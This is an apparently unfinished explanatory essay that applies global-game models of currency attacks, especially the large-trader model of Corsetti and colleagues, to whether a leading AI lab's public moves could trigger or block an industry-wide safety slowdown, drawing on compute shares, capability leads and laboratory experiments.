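# How one leading AI lab's signals can start or prevent industry-wide safety coordination

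## What a global game is and why it bears on AI labs

Safety coordination among AI labs is the problem of getting frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to slow down together when none wants to slow down alone. Each lab may prefer a slower pace if enough of its rivals slow down too. If too few do, the cautious lab falls behind and the technology advances without it. Each lab's choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do.

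Several people and companies in the industry took this position openly in 2026. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic wrote in June that a worldwide slowdown would probably be a good thing, but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic thought a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition that gave "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could ease off by itself. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" of improvement. Yet Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement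 on safety* that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time. The industry's proposals depended instead on mutual collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation.

Economists study situations like this with global games. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) defined a global game as one in which the payoffs are drawn at random from a given class of games and each player observes them with some error. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) applied the idea to speculators who profit from selling a currency only if enough others sell it too. Later work extended it to bank runs and debt pricing. In all these settings, economists use the theory to study what determines whether anyone acts when everyone would act if the others did.

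### Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas

Two simple games describe a pair of labs that would both be better off slowing down together. The first is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but either can catch a hare alone. In the illustrative table below, the first number in each cell is lab A's payoff and the second is lab B's.

| Stag hunt | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
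|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Lab A races | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. This game has two stable equilibria, one where both labs slow and one where both race. If B slows, A does best by slowing (3 against 2), and if B races, A does best by racing (2 against 0). A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. With these payoffs, A slows only if it thinks the chance that B will slow is at least two thirds.

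A lab that races while its rival slows earns 2 in the stag hunt and 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. The other payoffs are the same.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing now gives each lab a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both slowed. Reassurance about the rival doesn't help, because even if A became certain that B would slow, A would still get more by racing (4 against 3).

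Commentators often confuse the two games. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described labs that might all be safer if they slowed together but that risked defeat if they slowed alone, and called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma". That description fits both tables equally well. To tell them apart, we need to know what a lab gains by racing against a rival that has already slowed, and people disagree about what real labs would gain.

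The answer can also change as the danger grows. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an example with two developers, each of which commits to safe or unsafe development throughout. A safe developer facing a safe rival earns 59. Turning unsafe would earn it 121.6 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster, which stops being worthwhile once the risk of disaster reaches about 0.515. Against an unsafe rival, a safe developer earns only 5.4 and an unsafe one earns 68 multiplied by the chance of escape, so matching the rival is worthwhile up to a risk of about 0.921. The only equilibrium therefore has both developers unsafe below 0.515 and both safe above 0.921, and either outcome can hold between those levels. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise found that racing and pacing can both be equilibria at intermediate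 levels of risk.

Actions are strategic complements when each player gains more from an action the more the others take it. Slowing has this property in both tables. In the stag hunt, a lab that slows loses 2 relative to racing if its rival races, and gains 1 if its rival slows. In the prisoner's dilemma, the loss shrinks from 2 to 1 but never becomes a gain. Complementarity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for one lab's signal to get the others to slow.

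### Common knowledge and several equilibria

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Early models of currency crises assumed that speculators had common knowledge of the fundamentals, written θ, which measure how strongly the status quo resists a joint move. In the simplest version, θ is the share of speculators who must attack a pegged exchange rate to break it.

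If θ is zero or less, the peg collapses without any attack. If θ is above 1, it survives even when everyone attacks. In between, the outcome depends on what speculators expect of each other. Suppose θ is 0.6 and this is common knowledge. If each speculator expects all the others to attack, attacking is profitable and the peg falls. If each expects the others to hold back, attacking loses money and the peg stands. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and the model doesn't determine which one speculators will hold.

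Morris and Shin observed in their 1998 paper that the European Exchange Rate Mechanism had been vulnerable for at least two years before speculators broke it in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own crisis. A theory with two equilibria can show that an attack was possible throughout those periods, but it cannot explain the timing.

They argued that common knowledge is a far stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose that each speculator's reading of θ may be wrong by up to 0.01 either way, and that everyone's reading is 0.6. Everyone then knows that θ is above zero, so the peg will not collapse by itself. But each speculator must allow that others may have readings as low as 0.58, and that those others must allow for readings as low as 0.56, and so on. The chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows" holds for thirty steps and then breaks, so people can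 be very well informed about the facts and still lack common knowledge of them.

### How small errors leave one equilibrium

Carlsson and van Damme worked out what happens when players lack common knowledge of the payoffs. *Global Games*, a survey by Morris and Shin (2000), describes their example. Two players decide whether to invest. Staying out pays nothing. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests, and θ − 1 if not. For any commonly known θ between 0 and 1, this is a stag hunt with two equilibria. The example then changes so that each player sees θ with a small private error.

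A player whose reading is below 0 stays out regardless. A player whose reading is exactly 0 also stays out, because the partner's reading is as likely to be lower as higher. There is therefore at least an even chance that the partner stays out, and the expected payoff from investing is no better than −½. The same holds for readings slightly above 0, so the cutoff for staying out rises, and the reasoning repeats from the new cutoff. It also works downwards from 1, since a player with a reading of 1 invests even when the partner has an even chance of staying out. The two lines of reasoning meet at ½. The only strategy left is to invest if the reading is above ½ and otherwise stay out, which economists call a threshold strategy. This result holds however small the errors in the readings are, as long as there are some.

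For games with two players and two actions, Carlsson and van Damme proved that players always choose the risk-dominant outcome as the errors shrink toward zero. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) describe this as roughly the best response to a uniform belief about what the other player will do. It need not be the outcome both players prefer. In the stag hunt between labs above, a lab that gives the other even odds of slowing earns 1.5 on average by slowing and a certain 2 by racing. Racing is therefore risk-dominant, although both labs would earn more if both slowed. A group can thus predictably fail to make a joint move even when its members know they share an interest in making it.

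The uniqueness result has proved fairly robust. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended it to any number of players and actions, though in some of those games the selected outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. Heinemann and Illing (2000) showed that it holds in the currency model even when speculators could use "sunspots", public events that don't affect the payoffs, as a cue.

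### The critical state with small traders only

*Does One Soros Make a Difference* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) sets out the benchmark for everything that follows, a version of the currency model with many traders, each too small to affect the outcome. A trader pays t to attack and receives 1 if the peg breaks, which nets 1 − t if it breaks and −t if it holds. A trader who refrains gets 0. The peg breaks if the share of traders attacking is at least θ.

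Each trader's reading equals θ plus a random error of scale σ. The errors are independent, with a symmetric distribution around zero. F(z) is the probability that an error, measured in units of σ, is below z. Traders attack if their reading is at or below some cutoff k. The critical state, θ₀, is the highest value of θ at which the attack succeeds. Two conditions determine k and θ₀.

The critical-mass condition says that at the critical state, exactly enough traders attack. The share attacking equals the probability that a reading falls at or below k, so

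F((k − θ₀)/σ) = θ₀.

The indifference condition concerns a trader whose reading is exactly k. For this marginal trader the expected return from attacking must equal the cost. The return is 1 multiplied by the probability that the true θ is no higher than θ₀, so

F((θ₀ − k)/σ) = t.

The expressions inside the brackets are the same number with opposite signs. Because the errors are symmetric, the two probabilities add up to 1. Hence θ₀ + t = 1, and

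θ₀ = 1 − t.

If attacking costs t = 0.4, the critical state is 0.6. The critical state does not depend on the size of the errors, although the cutoff k does. If the errors are normally distributed with σ = 0.1, k is about 0.625, and a small difference in fundamentals can decide whether an attack succeeds. When θ is 0.55, about 77% of traders see a reading below the cutoff and attack, and the attack succeeds because it needs only 55%. When θ is 0.65, only about 40% attack, and the attack fails because it needs 65%.

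This is because the marginal trader, whose reading is k, knows roughly where θ is but not whether other traders' readings are higher or lower. The trader could be the most optimistic in the market, the most pessimistic, or anywhere in between. Morris and Shin's survey shows that the marginal trader then considers every share of others attacking, from none to all, equally likely. An attack that needs 60% of traders therefore has a 0.4 chance of success, which is just enough to make attacking worthwhile at a cost of 0.4. If the attack needed 70%, the marginal trader would see a 0.3 chance of success and stay out, and so would everybody else, even though they would all profit from attacking together.

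Giving the marginal trader even odds of success is a mistake. Morris and Shin did this in a formula in the 1998 paper and corrected it in the survey after the economist Frank Heinemann pointed out the error.

For AI labs, attacking corresponds to slowing down, and the peg corresponds to the existing race. θ is the share of labs that must slow for the slowdown to work, and t is what a lab gives up by slowing, relative to the reward from success. With t = 0.4, labs would slow together if 60% of them were enough but would keep racing if 70% were needed. Lowering t to 0.2 would raise the critical state to 0.8.

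The model fits AI labs imperfectly. A trader who stays out of a successful attack earns nothing from it, but a lab that keeps racing while others slow can free-ride on the safer world they create. If labs get the full benefit whether or not they slow, a small player never gains by joining, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The reward of 1 must therefore stand for something that only the labs that slow receive, or that they would lose if they resumed racing. There are also only a handful of frontier labs, and a leading one is large enough that its choice alone can noticeably change the chances of a joint slowdown.

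### Public signals, cheap talk and costly signals

A private signal, such as a lab's unpublished test results, reaches one player, while a public signal reaches everyone, and everyone knows that it has. Players therefore learn from a public signal about both θ and what the other players now believe. Morris and Shin call the resulting extra influence the publicity multiplier, and use it to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious. They also cite Michael Chwe's research on the Super Bowl, the American football final, where the price of advertising per viewer is unusually high. Chwe found that the companies paying a premium for such large audiences sell products, such as computers and beer, that people buy partly because others do.

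Public information can bring back multiple equilibria because it restores some of the common knowledge that private errors removed. In the investment game with normally distributed signals, if the public signal has a standard deviation of 0.1, there is a single equilibrium only if the private signals are precise enough that their standard deviation is below about 0.034. Otherwise, two self-fulfilling outcomes can return. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* notes that market prices also gather private information and make it public, so more accurate private signals may themselves bring back several equilibria. A public announcement is therefore powerful but not automatically helpful. Morris and Shin recommended "town hall meeting" announcements, where everyone can see that everyone else is listening, as a way to steady a fundamentally sound currency, but the same publicity would spread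 bad news just as efficiently.

Players may not believe an announcement if it is cheap talk, meaning that its sender faces no penalty for failing to honour it. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. His reply, as quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), began "I think so" and did not commit Google DeepMind to anything.

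Cheap talk can sometimes help players coordinate. Morris and Shin considered a version of the two-player investment game in which players can tell each other their readings before choosing. If neither player benefits from the other's investment unless both invest, honest reports are an equilibrium and the players reach the efficient outcome. But if each gains a little from the other's investment regardless of what it does itself, each wants to persuade the other to invest even when it plans to stay out, and fully honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. Labs are probably in this second position, since a lab benefits commercially when its rivals slow down. Their statements in favour of a joint slowdown therefore deserve less weight.

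A costly signal is an act expensive enough that a sender would be unlikely to take it without the intention it conveys. A lab that holds back a finished model gives up revenue, which a lab that meant to race would seldom do. But if the model was not ready, or the lab lacked the chips to serve it, the delay gives up little revenue and so reveals little about the lab's willingness to slow. Rivals must also be able to see the act before they make their own choices. In the currency model of Corsetti and colleagues, a large trader has much more influence when it moves first, in full view of the small traders, than when it moves at the same time as they do.

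## How one large player changes what many small ones do

When all the traders in a currency market are small, an attack on the peg succeeds as long as θ is no higher than 1 − t. Corsetti and colleagues asked what changes when one trader is big. The question had become political during the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, when the financier George Soros and Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, quarrelled in public over the role of large speculators. Regulators then called for banks and hedge funds to disclose more about their positions, but disclosure could backfire if small traders follow the big ones.

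Corsetti and colleagues concluded that a large trader generally makes a currency peg more fragile, mainly because its presence makes the small traders more willing to attack, and less because of the money it brings. Its influence comes from its size, the quality of its information and whether others can see it move, and the model can vary each of these separately.

### Two critical states instead of one

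The large trader can sell up to a share λ of everything the market could sell, and the small traders together can sell the remaining 1 − λ. Attacking still costs t and still returns 1 if the peg breaks. The peg breaks if the total share attacking is at least θ. For now, everyone chooses at the same time.

Each small trader's reading of θ has an error of scale σ, as before. The large trader's reading has an error of scale τ. G describes the large trader's errors in the same way that F describes the small traders' errors. If τ is much smaller than σ, the large trader is much better informed than any small one.

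Suppose first that λ is 1, so the large trader is the whole market and has nobody to coordinate with. It attacks whenever it thinks the probability that θ is 1 or lower is at least t. With precise information, it breaks every peg that can be broken, whereas small traders on their own attack only up to θ = 1 − t. Between 1 − t and 1, everyone would profit from an attack, but small traders fail to make it. With a large trader of intermediate size, some of these attacks happen.

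With λ between 0 and 1, small traders attack if their reading is at or below a cutoff k, and there are two critical states. The lower one, θ⁻, is the highest θ at which the small traders succeed without the large trader:

(1 − λ) F((k − θ⁻)/σ) = θ⁻.

The upper one, θ⁺, is the highest θ at which the attack succeeds with the large trader's help:

λ + (1 − λ) F((k − θ⁺)/σ) = θ⁺.

The peg breaks below θ⁻ and holds above θ⁺, whatever the large trader does. Between these two thresholds, the large trader's choice determines whether the peg holds.

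The large trader profits from attacking whenever θ is at or below θ⁺, because its own participation is then enough. Its cutoff K is therefore the reading at which it gives that event a probability of exactly t:

G((θ⁺ − K)/τ) = t.

A small trader has a harder problem, since it must guess both θ and what the large trader will do. For a small trader whose reading is exactly k,

P(θ ≤ θ⁻) + P(θ⁻ < θ ≤ θ⁺ and the large trader attacks) = t.

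Corsetti and colleagues proved that these conditions have only one solution, and that no other strategies survive when players repeatedly rule out bad choices. As errors become tiny, the outcome in their model depends on whether the large trader or the small traders have the smaller errors, so the large trader's information matters separately from its size. In two-action games where all the players are alike, the outcome in this limit does not depend on how the errors are distributed.

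### A worked example

Suppose t is 0.4, λ is 0.5, and both kinds of error become very small. The large trader then attacks almost exactly when θ is below θ⁺, so θ⁺ is the critical state for the whole market. Without a large trader, the critical state would be 0.6.

To find θ⁺, we need to know how confident a small trader must be that θ is below θ⁺ before it will attack. Call this probability p. Because the errors are symmetric, a share 1 − p of the small traders attack when θ is exactly at the critical state. Adding the large trader gives

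θ⁺ = λ + (1 − λ)(1 − p).

If the large trader is much better informed than the small traders, the small traders can count on it to attack whenever θ is below θ⁺. A small trader then needs only enough confidence to cover its cost, so p is 0.4. At the critical state, 60% of the small traders attack. They contribute 0.3 and the large trader contributes 0.5, so the critical state is 0.8.

If the large trader is much worse informed, the small traders cannot rely on it to attack. Near the critical state, it attacks with a probability of about 1 − t, or 0.6, where t is the cost of attacking. The small traders can supply at most 0.5, which is too little in this region, so an attack pays only if the large trader joins and θ is low enough. If p is the probability that θ is low enough, the marginal small trader needs 0.6 × p = 0.4, or p = 2/3. Only a third of small traders therefore attack at the critical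 state, which is about 0.67.

Between these extremes, the critical state always rises as the large trader's information improves relative to the small traders'. When their information is equally precise and its errors are normally distributed, the equations give a critical state of about 0.75.

A large trader changes how each small trader behaves. A small trader who reads θ as 0.7 stays out when there is no large trader but attacks when there is a well-informed one, because the cutoff has moved up to 0.8.

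### Why more size doesn't always help

For a very well informed large trader, the critical state is 1 − t + λt, where λ is the trader's size. When t is 0.4, the critical state rises steadily from 0.6 when λ is 0 to 1 when λ is 1.

When the large trader is very badly informed, its size doesn't change the critical state until λ exceeds t. Until then, the critical state stays at 1 − t, as it would without the large trader. If λ is 0.2, for example, the large trader adds 0.2 to an attack it joins, but the share of small traders attacking at the critical state falls from 60% to 50% because they now depend partly on someone whose judgement they distrust. The two effects cancel exactly, so the total is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

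In intermediate cases, Corsetti and colleagues could not rule out that a slight increase in the large trader's size makes attacks rarer. They did show that when everyone's information is precise, adding a large trader of any size never lowers the critical state. Increasing the large trader's size is certain to help attacks once the small traders alone can no longer break the peg at the critical state.

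### Moving first, in public

The simultaneous game leaves out what people most often notice about large traders, namely that others watch them. Corsetti and colleagues therefore added a second version with two periods. Each trader may attack only once, in either period, and cannot reverse the attack. Before the second period, everyone sees what everyone else did in the first.

Small traders in the model always wait. A single small trader's attack is too insignificant to persuade anyone, so it gains nothing by going early, while waiting carries no penalty and lets it see what the large trader did. The large trader knows the small ones will wait, so it would learn nothing by waiting too. If it is going to attack at all, it does better to attack in the first period, when the small traders can still respond.

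If the large trader is badly informed, its move reveals little about θ, but it still shows the small traders whether it has joined the attack. If it attacks, half of the market is attacking before the small traders decide. At the critical state, 60% of them join, so that state is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If it holds back, the small traders must succeed alone, and the critical state is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

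If the large trader is far better informed, its move reveals nearly everything the small traders want to know, so they ignore their own readings and attack exactly when it does. When everyone attacks, any peg with θ up to 1 breaks. The formulas then no longer depend on the large trader's size. Even with λ = 0.1, the critical state after an attack rises from 0.64 toward 1 as the large trader's information improves.

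| Critical state when t = 0.4 and λ = 0.5 | Large trader much better informed | Large trader much worse informed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves at once | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Large trader moves first and attacks | 1 | 0.8 |
| Large trader moves first and holds back | 0 | 0.3 |

The right-hand column shows that when a badly informed large trader moves first, joining raises the critical state by λt above the benchmark of 1 − t, and staying out lowers it by λ(1 − t). In the example, joining raises it by 0.2 and staying out lowers it by 0.3. The large trader has more effect by staying out when attacking is cheap, because small traders are already inclined to attack, and more effect by joining when attacking is expensive.

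### Limits of the model

The clean results depend on everyone having very precise information. When errors are larger, the large trader may misjudge the situation and stay out of an attack that would have succeeded. Suppose θ is 0.55 and λ is 0.5. A market of only small traders with precise information would break this peg, since 0.55 is below 0.6. With the large trader in the market, the small traders can contribute at most 0.5, which is below θ, so the attack fails if the large trader mistakenly stays out. When information is less precise, a large trader therefore makes some attacks more likely to succeed and others less likely, and Corsetti and colleagues could not determine the overall effect in general.

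A referee suggested to them that a badly informed large trader might even make small traders more timid than they would be without one. They found no example of this in their simulations, but considered the simulations inconclusive.

They also assumed that the large trader wants the attack to succeed. An American pension fund that owns many shares in the country under attack would rather the peg held, although it might join an attack that it thought was coming anyway. A large trader in that position makes attacks less likely. The model leaves out a large trader's reasons for secrecy. Real traders often build up a position quietly, because prices would move against them if others knew.

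Finally, the model has only one large trader. When several players can each influence the others, the small traders' reason to wait no longer applies to everyone, and the order in which players move becomes much harder to work out.

### Translating the model to AI labs

Corsetti and colleagues wrote about currencies, so applying their model to AI labs is only an analogy. The labs' "attack" could be a joint slowdown against the race or a joint acceleration against whatever restraint exists.

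| In the model | Joint slowdown | Joint acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking | Slowing training or releases | Training faster, testing less or releasing earlier |
| The peg | The current race | Existing restraint, such as testing before release |
| θ | Share of frontier capacity that must slow for the slowdown to work | Share of frontier capacity that must speed up for restraint to collapse |
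| t | What a lab gives up by slowing, relative to its reward if the slowdown works | What a lab risks by rushing, relative to its gain if restraint collapses |
| λ | The leading lab's share of frontier capacity | The same |
| τ compared with σ | How much better the leader knows the dangers, and what a slowdown would take | How much better the leader knows what the next models can do, and how weak the restraint is |
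| A public first move | A pause that rivals can check | A release or demonstration |

The same lab can be the large player in both games. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei acknowledged that a company can pull the others toward safer practices more strongly when it is in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

Amodei describes the first effect as working through recruitment. Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. According to Amodei, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This changes rivals' payoffs, since a lab that refuses to follow loses staff. In the model's terms, it lowers t, whereas Corsetti and colleagues' large trader adds weight and changes what others believe. A leading lab could do both. However, Amodei runs Anthropic and offers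 no measurements of how strong the effect is.

The costs of slowing and rushing need not be equal, and the difference affects what a leader can do. Suppose the cost t is 0.7 for slowing and 0.1 for rushing, and the leader has λ = 0.28 but is much worse informed than the small players, so that only its size counts. In the slowdown game, small players alone would succeed for any θ up to 0.3. The leader raises that limit to about 0.5 by publicly slowing first. In the acceleration game, restraint among small players alone would collapse for any θ up to 0.9. The leader barely raises that limit by rushing (to 0.93), but lowers it to about 0.65 by publicly holding back. With these made-up but plausible costs, a leading lab's restraint matters in both games, while its decision to rush matters little because the others were likely to rush anyway.

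The pension fund also has counterparts among AI labs. A lab that has promised investors rapid growth may want a slowdown to fail, even if it would join one that looked certain to succeed. Its presence then makes a slowdown harder. A lab that is comfortably ahead may instead want existing restraint to hold, and so may help prevent a scramble.

Besides free-riding, the model fits AI labs poorly in other ways. A trader in the model cannot undo an attack, but a lab that has paused training can resume the next day, so an announced pause counts as a first move only if it would be hard to reverse. The model's two periods represent the short time traders need to see and respond to a trade, while rival labs may need months to confirm that a lab has slowed. No frontier lab is small in the model's sense, because each is big enough to influence the others. Even the leader may therefore prefer to wait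 and see what its rivals do.

### How large the leading lab is

The most natural measure of λ is a lab's share of computing power, because a slowdown would restrict how much of that power goes into building stronger models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power each of five American labs was using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The table below shows each lab's share of the five labs' total, and its last two columns apply the formulas for a badly informed first mover with t = 0.4.

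| Lab | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Share (λ) | Critical state if it slows first | Critical state if it openly declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | 0.64 | 0.54 |

None of them is close to the λ of 0.5 in the worked example. The estimates are rough, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta, because Epoch AI had to guess how their parent companies divide chips between the labs and other uses. Google DeepMind's 90% range is about 1.0 million to 2.5 million. Even at the top of that range, with the other labs at their central estimates, its share would be about 36%.

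A leader with a share of about a quarter can help bring about a slowdown that needs everyone, but its example isn't enough. If a slowdown fails whenever even SpaceXAI keeps racing, θ is above 0.9. Small players alone would then slow together only if doing so meant giving up less than 0.1 of the reward. If OpenAI publicly slowed first, that limit could rise to about 0.14. The slowdown would still depend mostly on reducing what labs give up by slowing.

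Other ways of counting make λ smaller. The five labs are all American, so adding Chinese labs would reduce every share. Epoch AI also found that frontier labs use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so OpenAI's share of the world total would have been below about 14%. The right total depends on who could replace a lab that slowed down. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). If a lab slowed down and gave up its rented chips, a rival might rent them, and the slowdown would then have removed less capacity than the table suggests.

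Labs also use some of their computing power to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its total for this and the rest for research and training. A pause in training would not affect the half used to serve customers.

The shares have also shifted since then. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. At that quarterly rate, Anthropic would spend close to $40 billion a year, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. The gap was therefore probably narrowing, which makes it less likely that either was dominant by the end of the year.

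### How far ahead the leading lab is

People often measure a lab's lead in months rather than chips, and in the model a lead of that kind is closer to an information advantage than to size. A lab that reaches a level of capability before its rivals learns first what AI systems at that level can do and how they go wrong. If the lead is long, rivals may do best to copy the leading lab, as small traders copy a large trader who knows far more than they do. If it is short, they have less reason to, since they can soon test similar systems of their own.

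By late 2026, the leading AI lab was only a few months ahead of its rivals. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, and at that rate five points is a lead of about four months. But progress had recently been faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, had scored about 161, so scores had risen about 13 points in six and a half months. At that rate, five points is a lead of only about two and a half months.

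OpenAI responded within days, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described the two new models as the top two on the same index.

The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded similar movement on its own index. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's best model with 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62, five points above its predecessor, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. In less than a month, Google had gone from eight points behind the leader to five, even though the top score had risen by seven.

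Such quick changes were normal. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported in July 2026 that the top place on Epoch AI's index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for about a year from March 2023, and no later model had led for much more than three months. If any lab has been dominant in the theoretical model's sense, it was probably OpenAI in 2023.

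Amodei similarly estimated in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Epoch AI put the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023 at 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The American labs as a group therefore had a longer lead over China than any one of them had over the others.

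The leading lab also varied by task. Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on robotics, 3D design and a test of scientific research, and Fable 5.2 ahead on physics reasoning and factual knowledge. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their new test of economically valuable work, but described it as bad at software engineering. A lab may therefore know more than its rivals about the dangers in one field and less about those in another. Rivals would have the most reason to follow a lab's lead in fields where its models were clearly the strongest, and only until their own caught up.

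## What laboratory experiments show about large players and leaders

Global-game theory makes predictions about what people expect others to do, and nobody can observe those expectations in a real currency market. Economists have tested the theory in laboratories, where they can set the payoffs, control who knows what, and repeat the situation many times with participants who earn real money. The results mostly support the prediction that a large or early mover makes others more willing to act. They also show that people who could lead often prefer not to, and that leading by example works much less well when success requires everyone to follow.

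### Thresholds and public information

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, turned the currency-attack model into a game for groups of 15 students, using a design they had set out in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001). They ran 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In each round, a student chose between a safe option, which paid 20 or 50 points, and a risky one, which paid Y points if enough others also chose it and nothing if they didn't. Y was a random number between 10 and 90. As Y rose, the risky option paid more and needed fewer students to choose it, so a high Y corresponds to a weak peg. In the most common version, the risky option needed nine of the 15 students when Y was 44, but only four when Y was 64.

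In 13 sessions, everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each student saw a private reading that could be up to 10 points too high or too low.

Most students followed a threshold strategy, as the theory predicts. Among first-time players, an average of 92% did so in each round. They learned this partly by trial and error, since only about 11 of 15 did so in the first round, compared with at least 13 in the last four rounds. The table compares the predicted cutoffs with the values of Y above which the risky option actually tended to succeed.

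| Cutoff for Y in the most common version | Safe option pays 20 | Safe option pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted with private readings | 42 | 66 |
| Observed with private readings | 44 | 55 |
| Observed when everyone saw Y | 40 | 53 |
| Best cutoff for the group | 20 | 50 |

The prediction was close when the safe option paid 20 points. When the safe option paid 50, the students took the risk at much lower values of Y than predicted. At a Y of 55, the risky option needed seven takers to succeed. The theory assumes that the marginal player considers every share of takers equally likely. Such a player would give the risky option a 60% chance of success and expect to earn 33 points from it. A student who gave up a certain 50 points to try for 55 had to be more than 90% confident of success, so these students trusted each other far more than the theory assumes.

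Public information made participants slightly bolder, lowering the cutoff by about 2.5 points and making a successful attack about three percentage points more likely. In theory, it could also have brought back several equilibria and made the outcome hard to predict, but Heinemann and colleagues found no sign of this. When everyone saw Y, a single cutoff separated successes from failures in 24 of 26 cases, compared with 9 of 24 when readings were private. Some of that difference arises because random errors in private readings can make an attack succeed or fail by luck.

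A group's history also mattered, although the theory leaves it out. When the safe payoff was 20, groups that had started with a safe payoff of 50 used a cutoff about five points lower than groups that had started at 20. Heinemann and colleagues suggested that students who had seen their group coordinate well in the easier game trusted it more in the harder one.

### Adding a large speculator

In *Experimental analysis on the role of a large speculator in currency crises*, Taketa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Arikawa (2009) tested whether a large trader makes small traders more willing to attack a currency. In an earlier version of the paper, Arikawa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Taketa (2005) described sessions with 70 students at Waseda University in Tokyo. Some groups had ten traders with one unit of currency each. Others had four such traders and one large speculator with six units, so every group held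 ten units in total. Everyone chose at the same time, and the large speculator had no better information than the others.

Students were more likely to attack when their group included a large speculator. According to the estimates, a small trader with a reading of 55 had about a 38% chance of attacking without a large speculator in the group and about a 65% chance with one. A large speculator with the same reading had about a 79% chance. Much of the effect may arise because merging six traders into one leaves each participant with fewer people's choices to guess.

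The 7,000 recorded choices came from only 70 people, so this evidence is weaker than it may appear. An earlier experiment by the same economists, *A Preliminary Experiment on the Role of A Large Speculator* (2005), had only partly supported the theory, and they changed the design afterwards. The large speculator also held 60% of the total, about twice OpenAI's share of the five leading American labs' computing power.

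Taketa and colleagues also concluded that a large speculator's arrival matters more than its departure, but their experiment doesn't establish that gaining a leader matters more than losing one. When the speculator arrived halfway through a session, small traders lowered their cutoff by about 8 points. When it was there from the start and left halfway through, they raised their cutoff by only about 3. Students may have grown bolder as the session went on, and the economists suggested that students took more risks once they had some winnings. If growing boldness lowered cutoffs by 2.5 points, a constant effect of about 5.6 points from the speculator's presence would produce both results.

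### Watching an attack build

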